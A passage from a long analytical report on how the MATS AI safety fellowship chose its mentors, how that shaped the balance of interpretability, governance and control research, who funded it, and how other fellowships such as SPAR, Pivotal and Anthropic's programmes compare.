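MATS suspected that its advisers had biases, and the middle band let it correct for them. It chose the thresholds partly to end up with about 80 fellows, so they were not a fixed standard of quality. Someone who averaged 6.5 might have got in easily if there had been money for 120 fellows.

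The advisers' ratings and recommendations also affected how many fellows each mentor got, which gave outside experts a say in a decision that MATS's executives had made themselves the previous winter. For returning mentors, MATS considered what their former fellows and its own research managers thought of them.

Even then the list of mentors kept changing. MATS accepted one very prominent researcher who expressed interest after the numbers were supposed to be final. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, so it gave more places to other mentors and turned to its waiting list. It ended up with 77 fellows, three short of its goal. Prospective mentors had asked for almost three times as many fellows as MATS could take.

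### Interpretability falls to 23%

Interpretability had the most applicants and by far the lowest acceptance rate.

| Track | Applicants | Accepted mentors | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
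| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| All | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

The table leaves out one of the 87 applicants, whom MATS did not assign to a track. "Agency" covers agent foundations, cooperative AI and related work on how agents behave and interact.

Interpretability made up 28% of applicants but only 18% of accepted mentors. Its mentors had larger groups, so its share of fellows was 23%.

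If MATS had instead accepted 38 mentors in proportion to the applications in each track, and the average group size in each track had stayed the same, interpretability would have had 10.6 mentors and 27.3 of 77.7 fellows, or 35%. The selection of mentors therefore lowered interpretability's share of fellows by about 12 percentage points.

This is probably a slight overestimate, because one large group may have raised the average. Neel Nanda had about eight fellows per cohort in this period. If he had eight that winter, the other six interpretability mentors had ten between them, or 1.7 each. If the 3.6 additional mentors had groups of that size, the hypothetical share would fall to about 32%, still well above 23%.

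On the same assumption, Nanda would have supervised 44% of the cohort's interpretability fellows, up from 36% the winter before, even though his group had shrunk. MATS accepted few interpretability mentors, which reduced the subject's share of the cohort but may have made it more dependent on one person.

MATS's figures do not show why so few interpretability applicants got in. Half the advisers worked on interpretability, so many of them understood the field. They may have judged applicants in their own subject more strictly, or the field's popularity may have attracted more inexperienced applicants. MATS may also have used the band between 5 and 7 to favour other subjects, in line with its spring announcement. Average ratings for each track would help distinguish these explanations.

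### Why governance stayed at about 10%

Governance had 17% of the applicants and 16% of the mentors, so its acceptance rate was close to average. But its mentors had only 1.3 fellows each, so it had 10% of the fellows. With average-sized groups, its six mentors would have supervised about 12 fellows, or 16% of the cohort.

The shortage of volunteers that Kidd had described in the spring had eased by then. If MATS had accepted all 15 governance mentors who applied and given them groups of the same small size, they would have had 20 fellows between them, or about a quarter of the cohort. MATS could not have matched the two-thirds share that Akash admired at ERA, but it could have had a considerably larger share of governance fellows than it did.

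In a January 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said the governance share had barely changed in two years. The advisers had given governance researchers relatively low ratings, even though many advisers worked on governance themselves. Kidd thought governance research was in some sense harder to do well because it was harder to see what to work on, though he accepted that people with a particular governance agenda had clear, practical things to do. He saw many more promising directions in technical research, and thought governments would need technical solutions ready if public pressure led them to regulate AI.

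Kidd added that MATS had never felt it necessary to give governance more weight than the advisers' ratings implied, since other fellowships specialised in it. MATS did make exceptions to the ratings for the sake of variety, so it could have made one for governance. Its choice not to is reasonable if an additional governance fellow would do just as well at GovAI or RAND, but harder to defend if those programmes are also turning away good people.

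### Objections to the advisers

MATS did not name its advisers when it published its account of the process. A commenter objected that summary figures about them were of little use in deciding whether to trust the result, because readers could learn little about the advisers' judgement from knowing that some had worked at AI companies or were interested in control. The commenter wanted names so that particular people would be accountable.

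MATS replied that it had promised the advisers anonymity. It compared the process to academic peer review, where reviewers can be honest because they need not fear reprisals, and said that the integrity of the process depended on MATS and its main funders. The commenter was not convinced, since anonymous peer review is fairly recent and, in the commenter's view, does not have a great record. As a compromise, the commenter suggested letting advisers choose whether to be public.

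MATS later did this, and ten of the 12 agreed. They included Nanda and Lee Sharkey, both long-standing interpretability mentors. In July 2025 MATS listed five of the ten as confirmed mentors for winter 2025–26: Nanda, Sharkey, Ethan Perez, Buck Shlegeris and Marius Hobbhahn. So people who competed for places were also helping to decide who else got them.

MATS required advisers to declare conflicts of interest. It ignored any rating that an adviser gave themselves and took other declared conflicts into account. This deals with the most obvious problem, but an adviser who mentors also has a smaller stake in nearly every other rating they give, because places are limited. With four reviewers, one who lowers an applicant's rating by four points reduces the average by one point, which is enough to move the applicant from 7.5 (almost certain acceptance) to 6.5 (acceptance only if MATS wants more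 variety).

There is no sign that anyone did this. An adviser could just as easily be too generous to people who share their approach. If MATS excluded every mentor from the panel, it would lose many of the researchers best able to judge the applications. But it could check for bias fairly easily by comparing panel mentors' ratings of applicants in their own subject with other advisers' ratings of the same applicants.

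All ten named advisers served again for summer 2025, and MATS added five more. Two of them, Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, had worked on cooperation between AI systems, which only two of the original 12 had covered.

Another critic thought that recent fellows were better at machine learning but knew and cared less about why AI might be dangerous. Kidd disagreed that the fellows had got worse, but accepted that more and more mentors cared mainly about whether a fellow could carry out research, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. He thought this was a good thing, and that the critic valued different skills from most of the mentors the advisers rated highly. So the panel's preferences affect the kind of person who becomes a fellow as well as the subjects on offer.

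### Acceptance rates for later cohorts

The number of people applying to be mentors kept growing, and MATS received 115 applications for summer 2025. According to MATS (2025), 98 fellows worked with 57 mentors that summer, which implies that MATS accepted about half of the mentor applicants. The acceptance rate fell to 27% for the following winter.

| Cohort | Mentor applications | Mentors accepted | Acceptance rate |
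|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | 7 | 100% |
| Summer 2023 | about 17 | 15 | about 88% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 87 | 38 | 44% |
| Summer 2025 | 115 | 57 | about 50% |
| Winter 2025–26 | – | – | 27% |
| Summer 2026 | 275 | about 55 | about 20% |

The last row uses Kidd's statement to Haimes that MATS had to reject about 80% of its 275 applicants, which would leave about 55. MATS has since reported a total of 100 mentors for summer 2026. That total may include co-mentors who joined a stream without applying separately.

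About 30 advisers reviewed the mentor applications for summer 2026. MATS accepted roughly the top 10%, who made up half of its mentors, and rejected the bottom 40% without further discussion. It chose the other half from the applicants in between, which gave its staff considerable influence over the mix of research agendas. Decisions on returning mentors depended on ratings from their former fellows and MATS staff. For new mentors, the staff listed the agendas they thought deserved extra support, looked for people working on them, and then filled the remaining places on merit. Kidd said MATS might want 20 different long shots, which together could make up a sizeable part of the programme.

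Interpretability remained less dominant than it had once been. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the winter 2025–26 programme was about 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, 12% agency, 10% governance and 9% security (a track MATS had added by summer 2025). His interviewer had asked about the number of mentors, so the percentages are probably shares of mentors. If so, interpretability had recovered from 18% of mentors to about 26% in a year, but evaluations had grown too.

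*A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, part of the unsigned analysis of MATS selection data, also allows a rough count for summer 2026. It covers 34 streams in the Empirical track, of which eight worked on interpretability, 11 on dangerous capabilities and 13 on control or oversight, with one stream counted under both interpretability and control. The analysis left out Nanda's stream. Including it, interpretability had nine of 35 empirical streams, or 26%. Its share of the whole cohort was smaller, because the cohort also had theory and governance streams. Nanda's stream is usually large, so interpretability's share of fellows was probably higher than its share of streams.

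### Why supervisors were still scarce

In the last three months of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people the field needed. The interviewees reported that technical organisations had too few senior staff to supervise newcomers, even when there was money to hire them. Each senior researcher could supervise only a few junior colleagues before the quality fell. Yet around the same time, MATS was turning away nearly three-quarters of the people who wanted to mentor its fellows.

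This is partly because mentoring a fellow is a much smaller commitment than employing someone. A typical fellow gets about two hours of a mentor's time a week for three months, and MATS finds the applicants and helps supervise them. An employer has to provide supervision for as long as a new hire needs it, and a bad hire is hard to undo.

A shortage of supervisors may even make researchers more willing to mentor. The interviewees said that organisations without time for training looked for people who needed little supervision, and that the best evidence of this was having worked with the candidate or knowing someone who had. A fellowship lets a senior researcher work with a candidate for three months before offering them a job, though some interviewees thought this was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who did well only under close supervision.

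Some of the rejected volunteers were presumably not good enough, but Kidd told Haimes that over the previous two or three years he had given other programmes the names of at least 100 good mentors whom MATS had no room for. In the same conversation, he still called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety.

Both statements can be true, because MATS had too many mentors only relative to the places it offered. For summer 2026, 275 people applied to mentor. If they had wanted 2.6 fellows each, like the mentor applicants for winter 2024–25, they could have supervised about 700 people. But 2,203 people applied to be fellows that summer, so more than two-thirds would have gone without a mentor even if MATS had accepted everyone who applied to mentor.

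The interviews are limited evidence. MATS called the results a synthesis of impressions, and it spoke to fewer people about governance than about technical research. Some large organisations had enough supervisors but could not get permission to hire. The interviewees also expected that within two to five years AI would reduce the demand for junior people who mainly run experiments. Senior engineers were already getting more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted bad code without noticing. If that continues, newcomers will need better judgement before anyone hires them, and will probably need more of a senior researcher's time to develop it.

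## What funders did about the mix, 2022 to 2026

No funder appears to have asked MATS for a different mix of research agendas. The published descriptions of Open Philanthropy's grants to MATS from 2022 to early 2025 include no conditions about topics, and MATS's retrospectives, acknowledgements and fundraising posts mention no such request. However, the grant descriptions are only a few sentences long and might leave out private agreements. Funders could also affect the mix without asking, because they helped determine how many places there were and which fellows could afford to continue.

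### Who paid for MATS

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has supported MATS since the first cohort. Much of Open Philanthropy's money comes from the foundation Good Ventures, which publishes many of the same grants. In the early years, its funding for MATS mostly went through two charities that helped run the program, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and AI Safety Support.

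| Purpose | Awarded | Amount | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 cohort | 2022 | $1.01 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Winter 2022–23 cohort | late 2022 | $3.59 million | Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy |
| London extension for that cohort | April 2023 | $0.25 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Summer 2023 cohort | mid-2023 | $1.67 million | Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy |
| General support and winter 2023–24 cohort | November 2023 | $3.37 million | Good Ventures, Good Ventures |
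| Summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts | May and June 2024 | $5.76 million | Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy |
| Extension for up to ten mentors and fellows | October 2024 | $0.71 million | Good Ventures |
| Research expenses, winter 2024–25 | from December 2024 | $2.32 million | Open Philanthropy |

These grants add up to about $19 million. The total is approximate because Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* lists a $660,000 grant that may already be included in the $2.32 million in the last row.

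Until mid-2023, Open Philanthropy described MATS as offering mentorship in AI alignment. From November 2023 it described the mentorship as covering "AI alignment, interpretability, and governance", although no fellow that winter had a governance mentor. Kidd used the same phrase when he asked the public for donations, so Open Philanthropy had most likely copied MATS's description of itself and was probably not telling MATS to add governance.

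It also put some of the grants under "capacity building", its programme to increase the number of people working on global catastrophic risks. A grantmaker with that aim might care more about how many good researchers MATS produced than about what they studied.

MATS has had other funders too. For winter 2023–24, Rocket and colleagues thanked Open Philanthropy, DALHAP Investments and donors on the funding platform Manifund. MATS named the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Foresight Institute and Craig Falls, an individual donor, among its 2024 supporters. In its report on the late-2025 hiring interviews, MATS thanked Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, but did not say how much each had given.

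### What a bigger budget buys

On its Manifund page, MATS told donors that several sources of funding let it run "larger programs with further research diversity". This is plausible, because MATS chose some of its winter 2024–25 mentors partly to make the research more varied. With less money, it would probably have dropped some of these mentors first.

MATS told donors that each additional fellow would cost $24,400 for summer 2024 and $35,000 for summer 2025. The figure had risen to $40,800 when MATS was raising money for its 2026 cohorts, though by then it described itself as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving".

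Even at these prices, a large funder could have changed the mix fairly cheaply. If MATS had accepted all 15 people who applied to mentor governance fellows in winter 2024–25, instead of six, it would have needed about 12 more places:

**12 fellows × $35,000 = $420,000**

Governance would then have had 20 of 89 fellows, or 22% of the cohort instead of 10%. Open Philanthropy spent more than five times as much on the same cohort's research expenses.

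The main funder could have afforded these 12 places, but a funder could reasonably have decided they were not worth paying for, because the advisers had probably rated the nine rejected applicants lower than the six who got in. In the debate over the winter 2023–24 retrospective, Akash said that if he were funding MATS he would probably push for many more governance mentors, but there is no sign that an actual funder did so.

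### An interpretability researcher's donation

Manifund gives selected people, whom it calls regrantors, a budget to donate as they see fit. Rocket and colleagues thanked the donors without whom MATS could not have run the winter 2023–24 programme, and singled out one regrantor, Tristan Hume. Manifund lists him as "Interpretability at Anthropic", so an interpretability researcher helped pay for the cohort in which interpretability was most dominant.

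In a comment on Manifund, Hume said he had been impressed by the calibre of the people he met at MATS. He gave the example of Marius Hobbhahn, whose interpretability research there had helped inform the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team. He also mentioned that Hobbhahn later co-founded Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for dangerous behaviour. He did not say that the money was for interpretability fellows.

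Manifund donors paid about $190,000 for 8.5 places that winter. MATS did not say which mentors got them. Interpretability's share was 44%. Without the donations, it would have been 36% if all 8.5 places went to interpretability, or 51% if none did. The donations could therefore have raised the share by at most almost nine percentage points, or lowered it by at most seven.

### Who could afford to continue

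Funders had a more direct say over what happened after the main programme. To join the four-month extension in 2024, fellows needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding. According to MATS, that funding generally came from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects. Of the 42 fellows from the winter 2023–24 cohort who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, 30 received grants. Another five already had grants they could use.

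The extra months mattered because ten weeks was rarely long enough to finish a paper. Many fellows told MATS that the extension was often the only time they produced work that others could easily assess, and about three-quarters of those who stayed published something.

The fund could have changed the mix considerably through its choice of which 12 applicants to reject. If interpretability had the same share of applicants as of the cohort, about 18 of the 42 applicants worked on it. Depending on whom the fund rejected, between six and 18 of the 30 successful applicants could have worked on interpretability, or 20% to 60%. But the fund may simply have rejected the weakest proposals. A breakdown of the 42 applications by agenda would show whether the rejections changed the mix.

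The fund also influenced fellows before they applied. MATS designed its research plan assignment around the fund's application form, so fellows had to describe the danger they were addressing, explain how their project would reduce it and list what they would do. The explanation was worth 40 of the 100 marks. It is sensible to ask for one, but it is easier to write for a test of dangerous capabilities than for a theory of agency that might matter in ten years.

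Open Philanthropy's money for research expenses, about $30,000 for each fellow in the winter 2024–25 cohort, could have had a similar effect. Experiments on large models need a lot of computing power, while agent foundations and most governance research need little. If most of the money went to computing, it helped the experimental agendas more, even though the grant was for the whole cohort.

### From fellow to mentor

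Small grants can also add to the supply of mentors. In the second half of 2023, Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd and two other regrantors gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues to explore developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS and so, as *Reviewing AI safety regranting* points out, knew more than most donors about whether his work was worth funding. Hoogland became a MATS mentor that winter.

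His group became the research organisation Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, the merged organisation received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, its largest AI safety grant so far.

Other agendas have benefited in the same way. Hume, Hubinger and another regrantor gave Apollo $335,000 in 2023, after it had raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn, later became a MATS mentor and adviser. But this can only happen in agendas that already have fellows, and governance had none in the early cohorts.

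Neel Nanda is a regrantor too, but most of the money he has given probably did not add to the influence of his large stream. His page on Manifund lists donations of about $587,000 in all, and judging by the project titles, only about $124,000 of that (21%) went to interpretability. His early grants included $70,000 for three projects on sparse autoencoders and $16,047 for computing power for four MATS fellows. His largest grant, $200,000, went to Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for very advanced AI.

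In its 2025 announcement, Manifund said it considered coverage of evaluations, mechanistic interpretability, AI policy and field-building when recruiting regrantors. This is the clearest case of a MATS funder planning for variety, though it applied to the people giving out the money and not to MATS's cohorts.

### Grantmakers as advisers and mentors

Some of the 12 advisers who rated prospective mentors for winter 2024–25 worked for grantmaking organisations. Their ratings gave them more influence over individual mentors than a general grant would have, although other advisers' ratings counted too.

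Coefficient Giving now has its own MATS stream, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Four members of the funder's technical AI safety team, which made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, mentor its fellows. The fellows work as junior grantmakers, investigating applications, looking for neglected projects and trying to persuade people to take them on. They may also draft part of a future call for proposals, which describes the research a funder wants to support.

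A fellow in this stream could therefore affect what many other researchers work on, and perhaps who can mentor a few years later. The stream also puts MATS in an awkward position, because MATS has to decide how many places to give to employees of its main funder. Two of the four mentors, Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau, list interpretability among their subjects, but the fellows' projects depend mostly on what the grantmaking team needs.

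Coefficient Giving also advertised for people to work on governance, in a funding call that closed in January 2026. According to Granted AI's grant directory, *1,000+ Opportunities*, the call covered subjects such as legal liability for AI and offered money for training and mentorship programmes as well as research. This comes closer than any of the MATS grants to an attempt to correct the shortage of governance mentoring. It could also work without MATS, since GovAI or a new programme could apply.

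### Did funders favour research that AI companies do?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, argued in the comments on the winter 2023–24 retrospective that the problem began before MATS chose anyone. He thought applicants were heavily skewed towards people likely to work at the leading AI companies, especially because funding had been "heavily skewing" towards research that could happen there.

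Habryka was replying to Kidd's figures on how committed fellows were to reducing AI risk. Mentors at the leading companies had rated their fellows 7.3 out of ten on average, and other mentors had rated theirs 8.0. Kidd suggested that the company mentors might be stricter judges, or have less committed fellows, or both. Habryka thought it much more likely that their fellows were less committed. Neither explanation shows where the funding went.

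Another of Kidd's comments partly supports Habryka. Kidd said it was quite difficult to start a new technical safety organisation with the funding then available, and that many former fellows had struggled to raise enough. When someone suggested that a team of three could reasonably raise $300,000 to cover its first nine months, Kidd asked why they thought it would be easy. By the end of the programme, funding was the second most common career obstacle fellows reported. If independent researchers can't count on a grant, company salaries become more attractive, as do the subjects companies hire for.

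MATS followed up with 18 of the fellows who had stayed for the 2024 extension and found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and then did. A third of the 18 were doing independent research.

Kidd made a related criticism of funders in *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a 2024 post about his $25,000 donation to a programme that helps academics from other fields move into AI safety. He wrote that the main technical safety funders had moved away from agent foundations and interpretability, and towards applied research or basic research useful for governance, such as evaluations. Yet he worried that PIBBSS might turn to mainstream interpretability because this could make it easier to fund. Interpretability was apparently losing favour but was still easier to fund than more unusual ideas.

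The timing suggests that funders may have influenced MATS's decision that same year to take fewer mechanistic interpretability mentors and more in oversight and control. Kidd had acknowledged in 2023 that funders' preferences partly determined which mentors MATS supported, and MATS could have anticipated what funders wanted without being asked. But MATS said it made the change because interpretability had taken up too much of the previous cohort, and Akash, who was not a funder, had made much the same complaint.

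Open Philanthropy's later grants do not quite fit Habryka's description. It gave $200,000 towards a 2025 conference on theoretical alignment research, and its record $160 million grant went to an organisation outside the large AI companies. These are only two grants, however, and Habryka was describing early 2024. A proper test of his claim would require classifying all the technical safety grants from that period by whether an AI company would have done the same research anyway.

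## Whether other fellowships show the same dependence on mentors

Neel Nanda's ten fellows were enough to shift the mix of topics in a MATS cohort of 63, but a group that size would hardly affect a much larger programme. If interpretability is just as common in programmes where no mentor has a very large group, a few mentors with many fellows can't be the main reason for its popularity.

SPAR, the part-time online programme, is a good place to look. Kairos, the organisation that runs it, counted 80 projects and 309 fellows in autumn 2025, or 3.9 fellows per project. (SPAR calls them mentees.)

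| Programme | Fellows | Share that a group of ten would make up |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal, typical cohort | about 25 | 40% |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 16% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 120 | 8% |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 309 | 3% |

A SPAR mentor would need 49 fellows to match Nanda's share at MATS. According to SPAR's *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*, mentors commit two to ten hours a week. Even at ten hours, a mentor could give each of 49 fellows only about 12 minutes a week. So if interpretability takes up a large part of a SPAR round, many mentors must have offered it.

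### Counting projects

*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Pranjal Garg, 2 December 2026) collects projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp (an online programme in which teams work on projects together). Garg had read many project descriptions while applying, mostly without success, for short research jobs in AI safety. The study treats each project as a bet on what newcomers should learn, and labels every project and stream with research themes to see where the field is placing those bets.

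This approach suits the question because it covers programmes with many small groups as well as MATS. But the labels only measure how often researchers offer a subject, because a project with two fellows counts the same as one with eight.

The difference could be large. Suppose 16 of SPAR's 80 autumn projects, or 20%, had been on interpretability. With two fellows each, they would have had 32 of the 309 fellows, or 10%. With six each, they would have had 96, or 31%. Garg's method would give 20% in both cases.

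Streams are even harder to count than projects. In summer 2026, MATS had a "megastream" in which a coalition of mentors offered projects on control, oversight, security, model internals and several other subjects. It would count as one stream, as would a single mentor with one fellow. Someone labelling the megastream could reasonably put it under interpretability even if only one of its fellows studied model internals.

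Many projects also belong under more than one theme. On SPAR's list for spring 2026, a project led by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, is tagged alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. Its fellows were to look inside a model for signs of deception or power-seeking and use them to stop the model before it acted. If every tag counts, the themes' shares add up to more than 100%, so they aren't comparable with the MATS figures, in which each fellow counts once.

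A combined figure for the four programmes would mostly reflect those with the longest lists of projects or mentors. SPAR had 137 projects in spring 2026, while MATS accepted about 55 mentor applications for that summer. Separate figures for each programme, especially SPAR's, are more useful for testing the effect of large groups.

### SPAR's policy projects

SPAR and MATS are easier to compare on governance, because SPAR has published a figure for it. In its call for autumn 2025, SPAR advertised more than 80 projects, of which more than 30 (about 38%) were on AI policy, a share it said it had substantially increased. Governance made up about 10% of MATS's winter 2025–26 programme, which was choosing its mentors at around the same time. Both figures probably count what mentors offered rather than what fellows did, so they are reasonably comparable.

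SPAR began much as MATS did. Student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford organised its early rounds, and the first 18 projects of one round were mostly alignment research. In a second call for that round, SPAR said it especially wanted more governance and engineering projects.

SPAR may have found more policy mentors partly because it asks less of them. Mentors can work remotely for as little as two hours a week, and SPAR typically looks for research experience similar to that of a late-stage PhD student or someone who has been through MATS. MATS's advisers gave governance researchers relatively low ratings, so MATS was short of governance mentors partly because too few people met its standard.

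A lower standard lets in mentors who may teach fellows much less than a MATS mentor would, such as a policy researcher with two hours a week for four fellows and little experience of supervision. But SPAR's fellows are part-time and unpaid, so the programme can try out a new mentor without paying for stipends and housing.

SPAR does not seem to aim for a fixed mix of subjects. Its spring 2026 call for mentors invited any project related to making sure that transformative AI goes well, including AI welfare and, for the first time, biosecurity. The organisers encourage subjects they want more of and then offer a very wide choice. Allocation is still supply-driven, but the organisers have made it easier for people with less common agendas to take part.

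### Who proposes the projects

Fellowships also differ in how much of the choice they leave to mentors.

| Programme | Who proposes projects | How people join them | What the organisers want |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Mentors | Applicants choose projects and mentors select among them | Any relevant subject, with encouragement for policy |
| AI Safety Camp | Project leads | Applicants apply to join a team | A wide range of projects |
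| Pivotal | Mentors | Fellows work with a selected mentor | Technical, governance and biosecurity research |
| Anthropic Fellows | Company researchers | Fellows choose after hearing pitches | Research that fits the company's priorities |
| Anthropic Residency | Company researchers | The company matches problems to residents | Work on problems that its researchers consider critical |

AI Safety Camp depends on project leads in roughly the way MATS depends on mentors. For its eleventh round, from January to April 2026, it selected the projects before inviting people to join the teams. One lead, Dr Waku, wanted to start a YouTube channel for short videos, which would not fit easily into most research programmes. The organisers can reject projects, but they need someone to propose each one and run it for three months.

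Pivotal's small cohorts make each choice of mentor more important. In a cohort of 25, a mentor with four fellows would have 16% of the places, the same share Nanda had with ten. Pivotal covers technical safety, governance, technical governance and the overlap between AI and biology. In one cohort its mentors included Stefan Heimersheim on mechanistic interpretability, Tyler Tracy on control and Oscar Delaney on the geopolitics of superintelligence. If Heimersheim had been unavailable, interpretability might have almost disappeared from the cohort without any change in Pivotal's priorities.

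Constellation's Astra Fellowship has a wider purpose. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes it as five months of funded, in-person work for people who want to move into AI safety full-time or found an organisation. It also has a track for field-building, such as running fellowships or advising donors. Someone who went through that track and had a mentor there wrote *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what the field needs from new recruits.

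Organisers have to decide to create a track like this, because a call for research mentors is unlikely to attract many people who run fellowships. Even then, the track's size depends on finding experienced field-builders with time to mentor. The review reports that these people are scarce, and that training programmes produce too few generalists compared with researchers.

### Anthropic's programmes

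Anthropic's fellowship also seems to depend on mentors, even though the company employs them. The program has run since early 2025, and more than 200 people have taken part. Fellows spend four months on experimental research that Anthropic wants to align with its overall priorities. Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and develop a project with their mentor.

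Fellows can work on areas including scalable oversight, control, mechanistic interpretability, security, model welfare and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study how it happens). Some of the work has been directly useful to Anthropic. One fellow found a way to block whole classes of new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) after seeing only a handful of attacks, and the company made it a key part of its safeguards.

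Anthropic also creates tracks for subjects it wants more work on. It advertised separately for security fellows for a round with a January 2026 deadline, saying that AI's impact on cybersecurity had reached an inflection point and that it wanted help using AI for defence. Few other fellowships specialise in this. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which almost half the AI company jobs on one specialist job board required security skills.

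Another new track is for philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, lawyers and policy scholars. According to Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, they will spend January to May 2027 testing and improving how well Claude reasons about questions in their fields. A policy scholar might write exercises in cost-benefit analysis, with a marking scheme. Most of the policy experts will work on the model's abilities, not on how governments should regulate AI, so someone counting fellows by profession could easily mistake the track for an increase in governance research.

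Anthropic sets priorities, but each project still needs a researcher with an idea to pitch and time to supervise it. The company said it had widened the programme's range by including mentors from more research areas.

Suppose a company running its own fellowship wanted ten of 30 fellows to work on security, but its security researchers had time for only four. It could leave the other six places empty, give them to other teams, or take the researchers off some of their own work. MATS can't do the last of these because it doesn't employ its mentors. A company can, but doing so could set back important work. If security is urgent, the people who understand it best are probably already busy with it, so mentors in a high-priority subject can have less time for fellows than mentors in a less urgent one.

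Over a longer period, Anthropic can also hire. More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined the company full-time, and some may later become mentors. The research staff available to supervise this year therefore partly reflect the company's earlier priorities, including its hiring needs two or three years ago.

The fellows' own choices matter as well. Larkin cites an estimate that the programme accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, which would be around 32 people. If researchers pitch more projects than there are fellows, some pitches will attract nobody. Unless the organisers step in, fellows could choose an exciting-sounding interpretability project over a security project that the company considers more important. At SPAR, applicants have to choose a project before they get in, so a mentor with an unpopular project may still find someone among them.

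### The Anthropic Residency

Anthropic assigns projects more deliberately in its Residency. Its researchers outline the problems, and the company matches them to each resident's interests and background. Every resident has a mentor and regular one-to-one meetings. The programme is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety, with or without a background in machine learning. Placements last six weeks to six months, and Anthropic took applications until 22 November 2026.

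This arrangement is slightly odd. Anthropic says it wants people who are good at framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing, but it will pay them at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year to work on problems that somebody else has framed. This is presumably because a physicist who has just arrived doesn't yet know which problems in AI safety matter or which ones other people have already tried.

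Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez have both mentored at MATS and signed up as potential mentors for Astra. Several programmes therefore draw on the same small group of senior researchers. An hour a mentor spends with a resident at Anthropic might otherwise have gone to a MATS fellow, so a new programme can add places without adding much supervision.

The Residency could eventually ease the shortage of supervisors, because experienced scientists who learn the field in six months may be able to supervise others much sooner than recent graduates.

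### Former fellows as mentors elsewhere

SPAR's standard for mentors makes it harder to treat the programmes as independent evidence, because former MATS fellows may meet it. If they do, MATS's 631 alumni are potential SPAR mentors, more than four for every SPAR project in spring 2026. SPAR listed MATS among the organisations its mentors came from that season.

If a third of a SPAR round were on interpretability, no single SPAR mentor could have caused this by taking a large group. But some of the mentors might have learned the subject in a large group at MATS, so large groups could still have raised the share indirectly, a few years later.

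Garg's data could help separate the two. SPAR names each project's mentors, and MATS publishes many of its alumni's names, so someone could look up how many of SPAR's interpretability mentors went through MATS and how many of those worked with Nanda. If hardly any did, interpretability's popularity would have to come from somewhere else, such as universities or AI companies' research teams.

One mentor now has little direct effect on the field as a whole. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If Nanda supervised eight fellows in each of two MATS cohorts, those 16 would be less than 1% of the total. This counts a part-time SPAR fellow the same as a full-time MATS fellow, who spends far more hours on research and is probably more likely to continue. But if each MATS fellow counted five times as much as everyone else,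 Nanda's 16 would still make up only about 3%.

### Programmes with places to spare

The review also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, even though some reject more than 97% of applicants. This limit has little to do with the number of mentors. These figures come from unpublished research by the review's writer.

Governance programmes have the same problem. The writer found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships in governance and policy, and guessed that their combined yearly number of fellows is in the mid-hundreds. At least a few had unfilled places, possibly because too few applicants met the basic requirements. Some governance jobs require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and people often have to live in Washington or Brussels, so many strong applicants to a technical fellowship could not simply switch.

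If these programmes recruited more mentors, they might only end up with more empty places. Along with Ryan Kidd's worry about jobs, this is a reason not to set a high target for governance at MATS. It also fits his argument that MATS could leave governance largely to specialist programmes. If those programmes produce about 500 fellows a year on top of the 2,000 to 2,500, governance accounts for between a sixth and a fifth of all fellows, well above its share at MATS.

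A place can stay empty because a mentor chose not to fill it, as when one MATS mentor accepted nobody in summer 2023. A programme with unfilled places may have had weak applicants, strict mentors, or central reviewers who rejected suitable people early because they had too little time for each application. Asking mentors to review a sample of rejected applications would help distinguish these causes.

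MATS has since started the MATS Residency, which depends much less on mentors' agendas. According to Larkin, it takes up to 30 people a year for six to 24 months, pays them a salary and gives them a high degree of independence to pursue their own research. Residents have advisers from AI companies and government institutes. If residents favour interpretability about as much as MATS fellows do, mentor supply probably explains less of what fellows work on than it seems to. The comparison would be imperfect, since residents are likely to have more experience, and some may have first learned their subject from a MATS mentor.
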